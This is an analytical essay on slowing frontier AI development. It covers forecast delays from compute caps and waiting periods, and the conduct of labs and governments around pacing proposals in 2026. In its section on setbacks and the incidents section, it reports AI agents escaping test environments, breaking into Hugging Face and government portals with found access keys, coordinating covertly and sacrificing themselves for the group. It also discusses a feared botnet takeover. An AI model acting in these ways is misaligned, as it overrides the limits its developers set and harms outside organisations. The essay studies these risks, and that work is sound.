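
### A year or three days

The largest and smallest estimates of the delay from pacing both come from the AI Futures Project. Dean and Larsen estimate that a 15 percent cap on capability research, starting in January 2027, would delay an intelligence explosion by a year. Lifland (2026) reports in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* that Anthropic's decision to postpone its next large training run by six weeks delays dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days.

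Gan's equations make the first estimate plausible. In Dean and Larsen's example, an unrestricted company puts 64 percent of its compute into capability research. Cutting that to 15 percent removes about three quarters of its research chips and, if the elasticity is 0.5, slows research to 48 percent of its former speed. A takeoff period that would have lasted 18 months then takes 27, because growing compute makes up for part of the loss. It takes almost 30 months with an elasticity of 1 and about 24.5 with an elasticity of 0.3. The delay therefore ranges from about 6.5 to 12 months, and the cap would probably also slow research before the takeoff period began. Dean and Larsen's estimate, which they call rough, is at the high end of this range.

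Anthropic's delay affects much less, because it postpones one pretraining run, the long first stage in which a model learns to predict text, while the rest of the company's research continues. The delayed run can use whatever researchers learn in the meantime. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) estimates that better methods make a given amount of compute about 3.5 times as effective each year. At that rate, six weeks of progress is worth about 16 percent more compute, so the later run should produce a better model than the earlier one would have.

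The year lost to the 15 percent cap is about 150 times as long as the two or three days lost to the training delay. Part of the difference comes from how much research each measure slows. If the cap lasted only six weeks, it would delay progress by about three weeks, some nine times as long as the training delay. The rest comes from duration, since the cap would stay in force throughout. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* also finds that lasting changes have large effects. In its model, if compute grows half as fast, the length of the tasks that AI can do also grows half as fast, so a length that had been doubling every six months would double every twelve.

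Waiting periods, during which a company may not use a new model for capability research, fall between these extremes. The forecasts below assume that the waits apply throughout takeoff. Lifland also assumes, generously, that a 60-to-90-day wait starts in January 2027 and covers every small improvement to a model. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, used the project's latest takeoff model to estimate how much a wait would delay superintelligence.

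| Measure | Estimated delay |
|---|---|
| One training run starts six weeks late | 2 to 3 days until dangerous capabilities |
| 14-day wait | 2 weeks until AI fully automates AI research, 4 weeks until it can do nearly all office work (Lifland); 37 days until superintelligence (Gould and Bostock) |
| 60-day wait | 126 days until superintelligence (Gould and Bostock) |
| 60-to-90-day wait | 2 months until AI fully automates AI research, 3.5 to 5 months until it can do nearly all office work (Lifland) |
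| 15 percent cap on capability research | About a year until an intelligence explosion (Dean and Larsen) |

Waiting 14 days before using each new model slows a company far more than a single six-week delay, because each wait makes the next model arrive later, and the company then has to wait again before using that one. The effect is still modest, because researchers keep using the previous model, which is only slightly worse. The AI Futures Project's earlier proposal was stricter and would have let companies use only models that had finished training perhaps nine months before.

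*Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags* (2026), another analysis from the project's forecasters, finds caps about as good as waiting periods or slightly better, and recommends ideally combining them. A cap slows research immediately, while a waiting period has more effect over the long term. The project is less enthusiastic about limiting pretraining alone. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested that developers agree not to train models beyond a certain perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, until people can understand and monitor AI better. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, think this would help less than other kinds of pacing. Companies can manipulate the measure, and as Pachocki concedes, it misses progress made after pretraining.

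These forecasts all come from one family of models, and nobody has observed a takeoff period to check them against. The ranking of the measures is more reliable than the estimated number of days, because it follows from how much research each measure slows and for how long.

Whether American companies could keep pace under the cap if China did not adopt it depends on Parrack's figure of a 3.5-to-1 American advantage in compute. With that advantage, an American laboratory could match a Chinese one that puts 64 percent of its compute into capability research by using about 18 percent of its own. The 19 percent in Dean and Larsen's worked example is just enough. Under a 15 percent cap, a Chinese laboratory that had caught up would then progress about 10 percent faster than the American one. A government could close this small gap by raising the cap a little, but that would leave no margin for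 smuggled chips or for Chinese laboratories pooling their compute.

Dean and Larsen think even a year is most likely too short to prevent an AI takeover, and want governments to use the time to set up something more durable. Lifland believes making the risk very small would take many years, far longer than the American lead, so it probably requires an agreement with China.

Alexander (2026), in *Against SURA*, also treats the lead as a limited budget. He would prefer a global pause, but failing that, he wants careful companies to use their whole lead for safety research at the last moment. He therefore rejects the idea that a careful company must stop even if its rivals don't, although he thinks the safety laws of 2025 cost almost nothing.

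The estimated cost of caution also depends on the baseline. Dean Ball signed the 2026 open letter calling for pacing, and *The Pacing of the Frontier* quotes him as wanting a temporary slowdown to a rate "still much faster than even today's". A company could be a year behind where an intelligence explosion would have taken it and still be improving its models faster than it did in 2026.

### The cost of setbacks

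Parrack also argues that pacing may lose a company no time, because a company that hurries has more accidents. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI's agents escaped their test environments, broke into Hugging Face and used a German software wiki as a message board. They retrieved American census data with access keys they had found online and got into a non-public Medicare statistics portal in Australia. OpenAI has since notified more than 100 organizations of misaligned activity by its agents. According to Parrack, failed training runs, forced pauses and a release that OpenAI cancelled in September have delayed the company by weeks to months.

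How much caution that would allow depends on how many chips the caution requires. The table shows the progress lost in a year, again assuming an elasticity of 0.5.

| Use of compute | Research chips given up | Progress lost in a year |
|---|---|---|
| Alexander's 2 percent, taken entirely from capability research | 2% | Half a week |
| A tenth of capability research moved to safety | 10% | Under 3 weeks |
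| Safety research raised from 6 percent of research compute to a third | 29% | 8 weeks |
| Capability research cut from 64 percent of all compute to 15 | 77% | 27 weeks |

Moving a tenth of capability research to safety would be justified on speed alone if it prevented three weeks of setbacks a year. Preventing two months of setbacks a year would justify even the third that Bengio and colleagues called for. But the 15 percent cap would have to prevent half a year of setbacks every year to make up for the slowdown it causes. That is more than Parrack says OpenAI lost, so supporters of the cap have to justify it on safety grounds.

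Setbacks may also delay a company less than they appear to. If Anthropic can postpone a training run by six weeks and lose only two or three days, a similar forced delay should set OpenAI back about as little. A company that cancels a release mainly loses revenue, because it can still use what it learned. It loses much time only if most research stops, or if staff have to drop their work to investigate what went wrong. Parrack's "weeks to months" therefore measures how long OpenAI's plans slipped, which is probably longer than the time it lost in the race.

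It also isn't clear that going slower would have prevented the incidents. A secure test environment keeps agents away from other people's computers however fast research moves, and a company that used fewer chips could still connect its agents to the internet by mistake. Slower development helps if engineers use the extra time to find such faults. OpenAI's experience is therefore better evidence for spending more on security and monitoring than for limiting research compute.

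Much of the damage also fell on organizations outside the race. Hugging Face and the Australian government had to deal with break-ins that aren't included in OpenAI's count of lost weeks. If OpenAI had to pay for that damage, it would have reason to accept a longer delay than its own setbacks alone would justify.

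## How laboratories and governments have behaved

A company that saw safety only as a disadvantage would take no more care than its customers or the law required. In 2026 several AI companies did more than that, or promised to, so their behaviour is some evidence of how competitors see the contest. But an executive who calls for a slowdown may want to impress recruits or hold back a competitor as well as prevent a disaster, and a president may agree to a hotline so that a summit produces a result. Statements alone are therefore weak evidence, and an action is more informative if the company or government gave something up to take it and did not wait for its rivals.

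### The incidents and the employees' letter

During the summer of 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta disclosed that AI agents had got out of tests and into outside systems. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive and until then a leading advocate of acceleration, said the Hugging Face break-in had forced his company to pause model training, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). The pause presumably put OpenAI at some disadvantage, since its rivals did not have to match it. But it came after an accident, so it shows only that OpenAI will stop when its own systems have visibly failed.

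On 28 July, a week after OpenAI's disclosure, employees of the leading AI companies published a letter called *Pacing the Frontier*. It had 1,134 signers on the first day, according to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*, and 1,224 by the next. They asked the American government to support an international effort to develop the "technical and governance tools" for deliberately pacing automated AI development, but did not ask anyone to slow down yet. They wrote that each company and each country is under intense competitive pressure not to slow down alone.

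The signers included Amodei, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki and Meta's chief scientist Shengjia Zhao, and both Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed the letter. Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* gives the share of each company's staff who signed: 9.8 percent at Anthropic, 3.3 percent at OpenAI and 1.9 percent at Google, including DeepMind. SpaceXAI's employees were notably absent. These percentages are weak evidence about the people who did not sign, because the count dates from the first day and the organizers seem to have concentrated on senior staff.

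Anyone whose employer had endorsed the letter risked little by signing it. Signing may also have been good for business, since a warning that AI companies could soon automate their own research implies to investors that the companies' products are about to get much better. Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, complained that the signers had played down the danger that AI could wipe out humanity. Mowshowitz thought the vague wording was deliberate and right, because it let people sign without agreeing on how bad the risks are.

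The letter is better evidence of what people inside the laboratories believe than of what their companies will do. Many signers hold shares or options that would lose value if their employer fell behind, yet they asked for a way to slow everyone down. Geoff Penington of OpenAI wrote that he used to wish big improvements in training were easier to find and now half wished they were harder. He also expected a coordinated slowdown to run into antitrust law, which happened within two months.

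### Amodei's plan in September

Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, argued that companies should now improve their models more slowly. One reason was that AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer because it was helping to build its own successors. The other was that the agents that attacked Hugging Face had worked together, with some sacrificing themselves for the group's success. He feared that in 6 to 12 months a similarly misaligned but more capable swarm could take over the entire internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers.

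Amodei saw little point in the pause that campaigners called for in 2023, because people could learn little about dangerous AI from the weak models of the time. He compares studying those models to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Today's models do show how things go wrong, so he thinks an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. Forecasters have estimated how much delay various measures would produce, and only something as strict and lasting as a 15 percent cap on capability research comes close to that much.

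His plan has three steps:

1. Every frontier company gives a team of outside evaluators continuing access much like an employee's, so that they can check its safety practices and report incidents.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with help from their governments.
3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance.

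Anthropic has behaved as a company does in a mixed-motive contest. It committed to the first step without waiting for anyone else, but that step is the only one that need not slow it down. Outside evaluators could still help to make pacing last, as Fudenberg and Koh concluded. Amodei writes that a coordinated strategy would buy time "without sacrificing commercial advantage or the United States' lead in AI". He evidently thinks that slowing down alone would sacrifice both.

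Altman, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk all backed the September call, according to Axios's *AI leaders beg* (December 2026). Musk's support is a little surprising, given how few of his employees had signed in July. But a company can agree that everyone should slow down without committing to do so before the others.

### The antitrust suit

On 18 September, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI. They alleged that public support from the companies' leaders for slowing AI development amounted to an illegal agreement among competitors (Associated Press, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown*).

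American antitrust law bars competitors from agreeing to hold back what they sell, because customers then get less for their money. An agreement to delay better models can look like that to a subscriber, whatever its purpose. Each company may slow down on its own, and competitors may generally lobby together for a law that slows them all, but they can't safely promise each other to slow down. The suit may well fail, since several executives praising the same idea in public have not necessarily agreed on anything, but a company's lawyers will worry about it long before a court decides.

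In several of the models, restraint depends on rivals trusting each other to be careful, but antitrust law makes it risky for them to give that assurance directly.

Amodei had asked the government for a narrow antitrust waiver for safety talks, while Altman said that safety work need not wait for one. Both have a point, because companies can compare methods for testing or securing models without restricting anyone's output, but a shared limit on the pace of development is much harder to defend in court. When the US Chamber of Commerce asked antitrust experts about this for *AI & Antitrust* in November, most opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators.

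The legal risk also offers an innocent explanation for companies' suspicious-looking requests for regulation. Companies that wanted only to prevent a disaster would still have to make them, because a law can impose the limit that they may not negotiate among themselves.

### The White House accord

President Trump gave them a voluntary agreement instead. On 29 September he and six executives signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, "super intelligence" being his preferred name for AI of any kind. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, lists the signatories as the heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta and Nvidia, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman, and Musk for xAI. They agreed that companies which train and deploy frontier models should have four layers of control:

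- internal controls that monitor what a model can do and whether it behaves as intended, during training as well as after release, and that keep it from breaking into other systems
- an internal team that checks whether those controls work and whether staff fix the problems they find
- an independent outside auditor or evaluator who checks the controls too
- an independent committee of the board of directors that receives all these reports and makes sure somebody acts on them

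The companies will also meet regularly to set safety standards. The accord does not limit the speed of development, and a signatory that ignores it breaks no law. Trump called it "morally binding" and said the companies should police themselves.

Outside audits would be an improvement where they don't already exist, and the model of three racing laboratories suggests that they would lower the risk somewhat even if nobody slowed down. But the accord is weak evidence of the signatories' priorities. Six competitors could sign it on one afternoon because it didn't require any of them to give up anything a rival could use. Nvidia, which sells the chips and earns more when development speeds up, could sign it as easily as Anthropic. The companies also had public opinion to consider. *AISN #83* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) describes a new movement called Team Human that demands an international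 agreement to slow AI down.

Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, reports that OpenAI also used that day to launch a range of products meant to make AI more persistent and independent. While Altman was speaking at the launch, the New York Times reported that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began breaking into outside systems. If the report is right, it is more revealing than a signature, because it concerns what executives did before the public was paying attention. Altman also said that OpenAI would delay selling shares to the public until it could make safety decisions with confidence, yet the company was reportedly seeking at least $30 billion from private investors.

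Amodei called the accord only "a start". David Sacks, who advises Trump on AI, took it as proof that the companies were accepting responsibility for safety.

### Anthropic's delay in November

On 30 November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) announced that Anthropic was slowing down before its rivals had agreed to do so. The company postponed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve the security of its model weights and the alignment of the model. *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (ABC News, 2026) adds that the company will extend the delay if it is not satisfied by January. According to Amodei, no incident prompted the delay. Anthropic also stopped general releases of new frontier models until its misuse filters improve, and began a trial in which it waits 14 days before using each new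 model for capability research.

Amodei calls six weeks "very substantial" in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. If the gap were three months, six weeks would be half of it. The forecasters who estimated that dangerous capabilities would arrive only two or three days later evidently disagree. The disagreement matters for judging Anthropic's motives, because a company that loses little from a delay can choose it without valuing safety much. The halt to new releases may be the larger sacrifice, since it can reduce revenue.

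One reader of *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) asked whether the delay might be "safety-washing", since Anthropic could have just finished pretraining one set of models and need the next weeks, and the chips, for the later stages of their training anyway. Another replied that a sham would be a big risk for a chief executive who had made such a public promise, because an employee might expose it. Both arguments are reasonable, and nobody outside the company can tell which is right without knowing how it is using the chips. Chips freed by a delayed training run go back into the common pool, and only disclosures like those Dean and Larsen propose would show how many moved to safety research and how many to other capability work.

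A third commenter, Roger Dearnaley, pointed out that Anthropic was also moving a significant number of researchers from capability work to safety. He thought it rational for the company not to stop alone if it believes there is about an 80 percent chance that things will go well if it builds the most powerful AI quickly, but only a 60 percent chance if someone else does. But every company can believe that it is the careful one, as in Tan's model.

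Some weeks before Anthropic announced the six-week delay, METR estimated that the company was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. METR had reviewed internal data and interviewed staff at Anthropic's invitation. At that pace, Anthropic could still make faster progress than in 2025 despite the delay.

The company's shares rose 15.9 percent on the day of the announcement, to $106.45. One day's trading in a stock that had been on the market for less than two weeks can't show why people bought it. But if investors had believed that OpenAI would gain every week the company spent on caution, that belief should have pushed the price down, and any such effect was too small to prevent a large rise.

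### A race to the top, or protection for the leaders

Amodei explains all this as a "race to the top", by which he means that a company can show that a responsible practice is feasible, and its competitors will then copy it to attract staff and customers. He is not referring to a race to build safe AI before someone else builds unsafe AI.

He gives recruitment as an example. When a candidate joins Anthropic because of a safety practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. After a few candidates have done so, he says, those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice. If that is right, a safety measure uses up chips but can also attract good researchers, so it sets a company back in the race less than its chip use alone would.

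There is some evidence that one company's safety commitments encourage others to make similar ones. Anthropic published a policy in September 2023 that tied stronger safeguards to more dangerous capabilities. OpenAI published its Preparedness Framework that December, and Google DeepMind published its own framework in May 2024. Anthropic also pledged to allow outside evaluation, and an accord with five other signatories followed within the same month, though it is weaker because it does not require giving evaluators the kind of access employees have. This does not prove that the others copied Anthropic, because governments and the public were pressing all of them, and the summer's incidents gave every company a reason to invite auditors.

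Competition can also lower safety standards when one developer's caution depends on another's. In April 2025 OpenAI revised its framework to say it might adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It promised to confirm first that the risk had changed, and to keep its own safeguards stronger than the other developer's.

Amodei admits to a tension in his strategy: a leading company does more to raise other companies' standards, but being ahead also accelerates the whole field. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, objects that Anthropic is running two races, one towards superintelligence and one towards better practice, and draws its competitors into both. If the best practice so far is still inadequate, as Mowshowitz believes, the improvement is not worth the acceleration, particularly since Amodei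 concedes that the race to the top works to some extent from second place. The objection depends on how much Anthropic speeds up the others, which no one has measured. But it is fair, and the history of leaks among American laboratories suggests that the effect isn't small.

Others deny that such companies are acting for safety at all. In November Amodei outlined a federal law with mandatory risk assessments, testing by government agencies or licensed outsiders, and embedded evaluators. It would also set a speed limit to prevent AI from fully taking over its own improvement, and create a power to block models whose capabilities exceed what their safeguards can handle. Axios reported that Sacks called the proposal "regulatory capture", meaning that the leading companies would use the law to keep out competitors.

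Whether a rule protects the leading companies depends on the kind of rule. An audit costs about the same whether a company has a thousand customers or a hundred million, so it burdens small firms more unless the law exempts them. A ceiling on capability instead stops the leading company and lets those behind catch up, as in Fudenberg and Koh's model. Leaders should most favor a limit on everyone's rate of progress, because it keeps companies in their current order.

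Amodei's proposals contain some of each, so the charge of self-interest can't be dismissed. He also asks Congress to pass three bills aimed at restraining China, which would help every American developer. Other parts of the plan are hard to explain as self-interest. He wants states to remain free to pass stricter laws in most areas, and companies to stay liable for harm they cause through carelessness even if they have complied with every federal rule. A company seeking only protection would ask for the opposite on both points. A chief executive's essay may differ from what the company's lobbyists press for in private. A rule that benefits Anthropic may still make a disaster less likely.

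### American officials and the hotline with China

The American government says the country is in an AI race and should win it. It presented its AI Action Plan of July 2025 as a roadmap for winning "a race to achieve global dominance" (quoted in Wilson Center, *America's AI Action Plan After One Year*, 2026). In February 2026 Michael Kratsios, who directs science and technology policy at the White House, led the American delegation to an AI summit in New Delhi. In his remarks there, he recalled with approval how Vice President Vance had tried a year earlier to move the discussion "from safety to opportunity" (Kratsios, *Remarks by Director Michael Kratsios at the India AI Impact Summit*, 2026). The White House's summary, *U.S. Promotes AI Adoption, Sovereignty, and Exports at India AI Impact Summit* (2026), lists the rejection of global governance among his themes.

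The same administration has nevertheless held American models back. By July 2026, Anthropic had suspended its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models entirely for several weeks to comply with export controls (Fortune, 2026). OpenAI had to delay the full release of GPT-5.6 and split it into restricted tiers after officials decided that it had similar capabilities. These interventions were costly to leading American companies during a contest with China, so officials evidently did not think that every delay helped China. But they limited who could use the models, and a company that can't serve a model to customers can still use its chips for research. The interventions show that the government fears misuse of finished models, but they are much weaker evidence of whether it fears losing control of later ones.

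The White House has taken a similarly narrow step with China. During Xi Jinping's state visit to the United States in September 2026, it moved to set up a hotline for reporting AI incidents and encouraged further cooperation. Amodei applauded this in November. Days after the visit, however, Trump rejected calls to work with China on AI safety, according to The Star's *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety* (2026).

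A hotline makes sense even between governments that intend to race. If the agents that got into an Australian government portal had got into a Chinese power company instead, officials in Beijing would have had to decide whether the United States was attacking them. A prompt explanation could prevent a serious mistake without weakening either side's models. But a government can report only the incidents it hears about, and the explanation helps only if its rival believes it. A hotline also would not affect the speed of development, which Amodei's third step addresses.

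The hotline therefore shows that both governments recognize at least one shared loss, but not that either would give up any advantage to avoid it. The United States kept its export controls through the visit and tightened them in November, and Amodei himself wants talks with China to go together with "holding the line" on chips.

### Chinese positions

Chinese officials usually link AI safety to access to the technology. The foreign ministry's Global AI Governance Initiative of October 2023 called for testing AI systems according to their risk and keeping AI under human control at all times. It also opposed exclusive groups that obstruct other countries' development of AI, and unilateral measures that disrupt the supply chain, a plain reference to American export controls. Premier Li Qiang made the same connection at the World AI Conference in Shanghai in July 2025, when he proposed a world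 organization for cooperation on AI and warned that the technology could become an exclusive game for a few countries and companies.

Chhabra quoted Xi's April 2025 Politburo speech to the Senate as evidence of Chinese ambition. According to the state news agency Xinhua, Xi also said in the speech that AI brings unprecedented risks and challenges, and he asked for systems of monitoring, early warning and emergency response. He wanted China to advance quickly and to keep the technology controllable. American officials take a similar position when they are being careful.

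Chinese experts have been more specific. In 2024 the country's technical committee for cybersecurity standards published an AI safety framework whose list of future risks included AI that copies itself, acquires resources on its own and tries to take control from people. The computer scientists Andrew Yao and Zhang Ya-Qin of Tsinghua University joined Bengio, Hinton and others in writing the Science article that called for a third of research budgets to go to safety and ethical use. At a meeting in Beijing in March 2024, they and Western scientists issued a statement of "red lines", one of which was that no AI system should copy or improve itself without explicit human approval and assistance. Amodei's speed limit, proposed more than two years later, addresses the same danger.

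China's diplomatic statements, like the American companies' accord, demanded little sacrifice. A country that is behind has good reason to favour restraint by the leader, and China's calls for open cooperation are also calls for access to chips. The domestic framework is somewhat better evidence, because it is aimed at Chinese developers and would be an odd way to influence Washington, but it doesn't prove that developers follow it. Few Chinese laboratories had published safety evaluations by 2025, which suggests that practice was well behind what officials and scholars were recommending.

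### Safety knowledge that rivals can share

Governments that won't slow down together may still be able to exchange knowledge that makes both sides' AI safer. The usual worry is that this would also help a rival build stronger AI. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025) argues that the danger depends on the area of research. The paper considers whether cooperation would advance dangerous capabilities, reveal sensitive information or give the other side an opportunity to do harm. It concludes that research into verification (ways of checking what a developer is doing) and shared protocols (agreed procedures for handling AI safely) may be suitable for cooperation.

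The table applies their three concerns to some examples. The last two rows are extensions of the argument.

| Knowledge | What both sides gain | What the rival could gain besides |
|---|---|---|
| How to check what a data centre's chips are doing | Each can tell whether the other is keeping a promise | Hints about how to fool the equipment |
| Procedures for reporting and containing incidents | Fewer accidents, and fewer misunderstandings about them | Very little |
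| Detailed tests of whether a model can help to build weapons | Earlier warning of a dangerous model | A guide to which knowledge a weapons builder needs |
| Training methods that make models follow instructions | Fewer models that act against their users | More useful models, as with human feedback |

Verification is the best candidate for joint research, because each side wants the other to have the resulting tools. A country that hopes to hold its rival to an agreement needs equipment in the rival's data centres that both trust, and neither will trust equipment that the other designed in secret. Joint research also takes almost no chips from capability research, because neither side has to train a large model, and it doesn't require either to show the other its weights.

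The harder cases, in the last row, are safety methods that also make AI agents better workers or soldiers. A government would be least willing to give these away. The contest over them can be close to zero-sum even though the safety benefit is real. A government could still publish them if it feared the rival's uncontrolled AI more than the rival's obedient AI.

### Simulated races

Researchers had watched people play out these events in a game before any of them happened. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) draws on 43 sessions of a role-playing game called Intelligence Rising, held over four years. Players act as governments and AI companies, and decide over several rounds what to develop and whom to work with as the technology grows more powerful.

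The people who ran the games reported that races tended to destabilize the simulated world and that international cooperation was crucial for avoiding catastrophe. Players often reached international agreements but had trouble making them hold. Companies' interests in the games clashed with those of their governments. Cybersecurity mattered a great deal, and an unexpected crisis could change a game completely.

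These are the facilitators' impressions, and the game's designers decided how dangerous its AI would be. Players face no real consequences for losing, so they may gamble more than a real official would, or cooperate more readily than one who has to answer to voters and generals. The games therefore show how informed people reason about a race under one set of rules, but they can't be used to estimate the odds of any outcome.

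Some of the pattern recurred in 2026. A crisis led people who had favoured speed to change their positions, and an agreement followed ten weeks after OpenAI's disclosure. In the games, agreements were fragile even when they contained real restrictions. The White House accord is still untested, because no signatory has yet had to give up speed to keep it.
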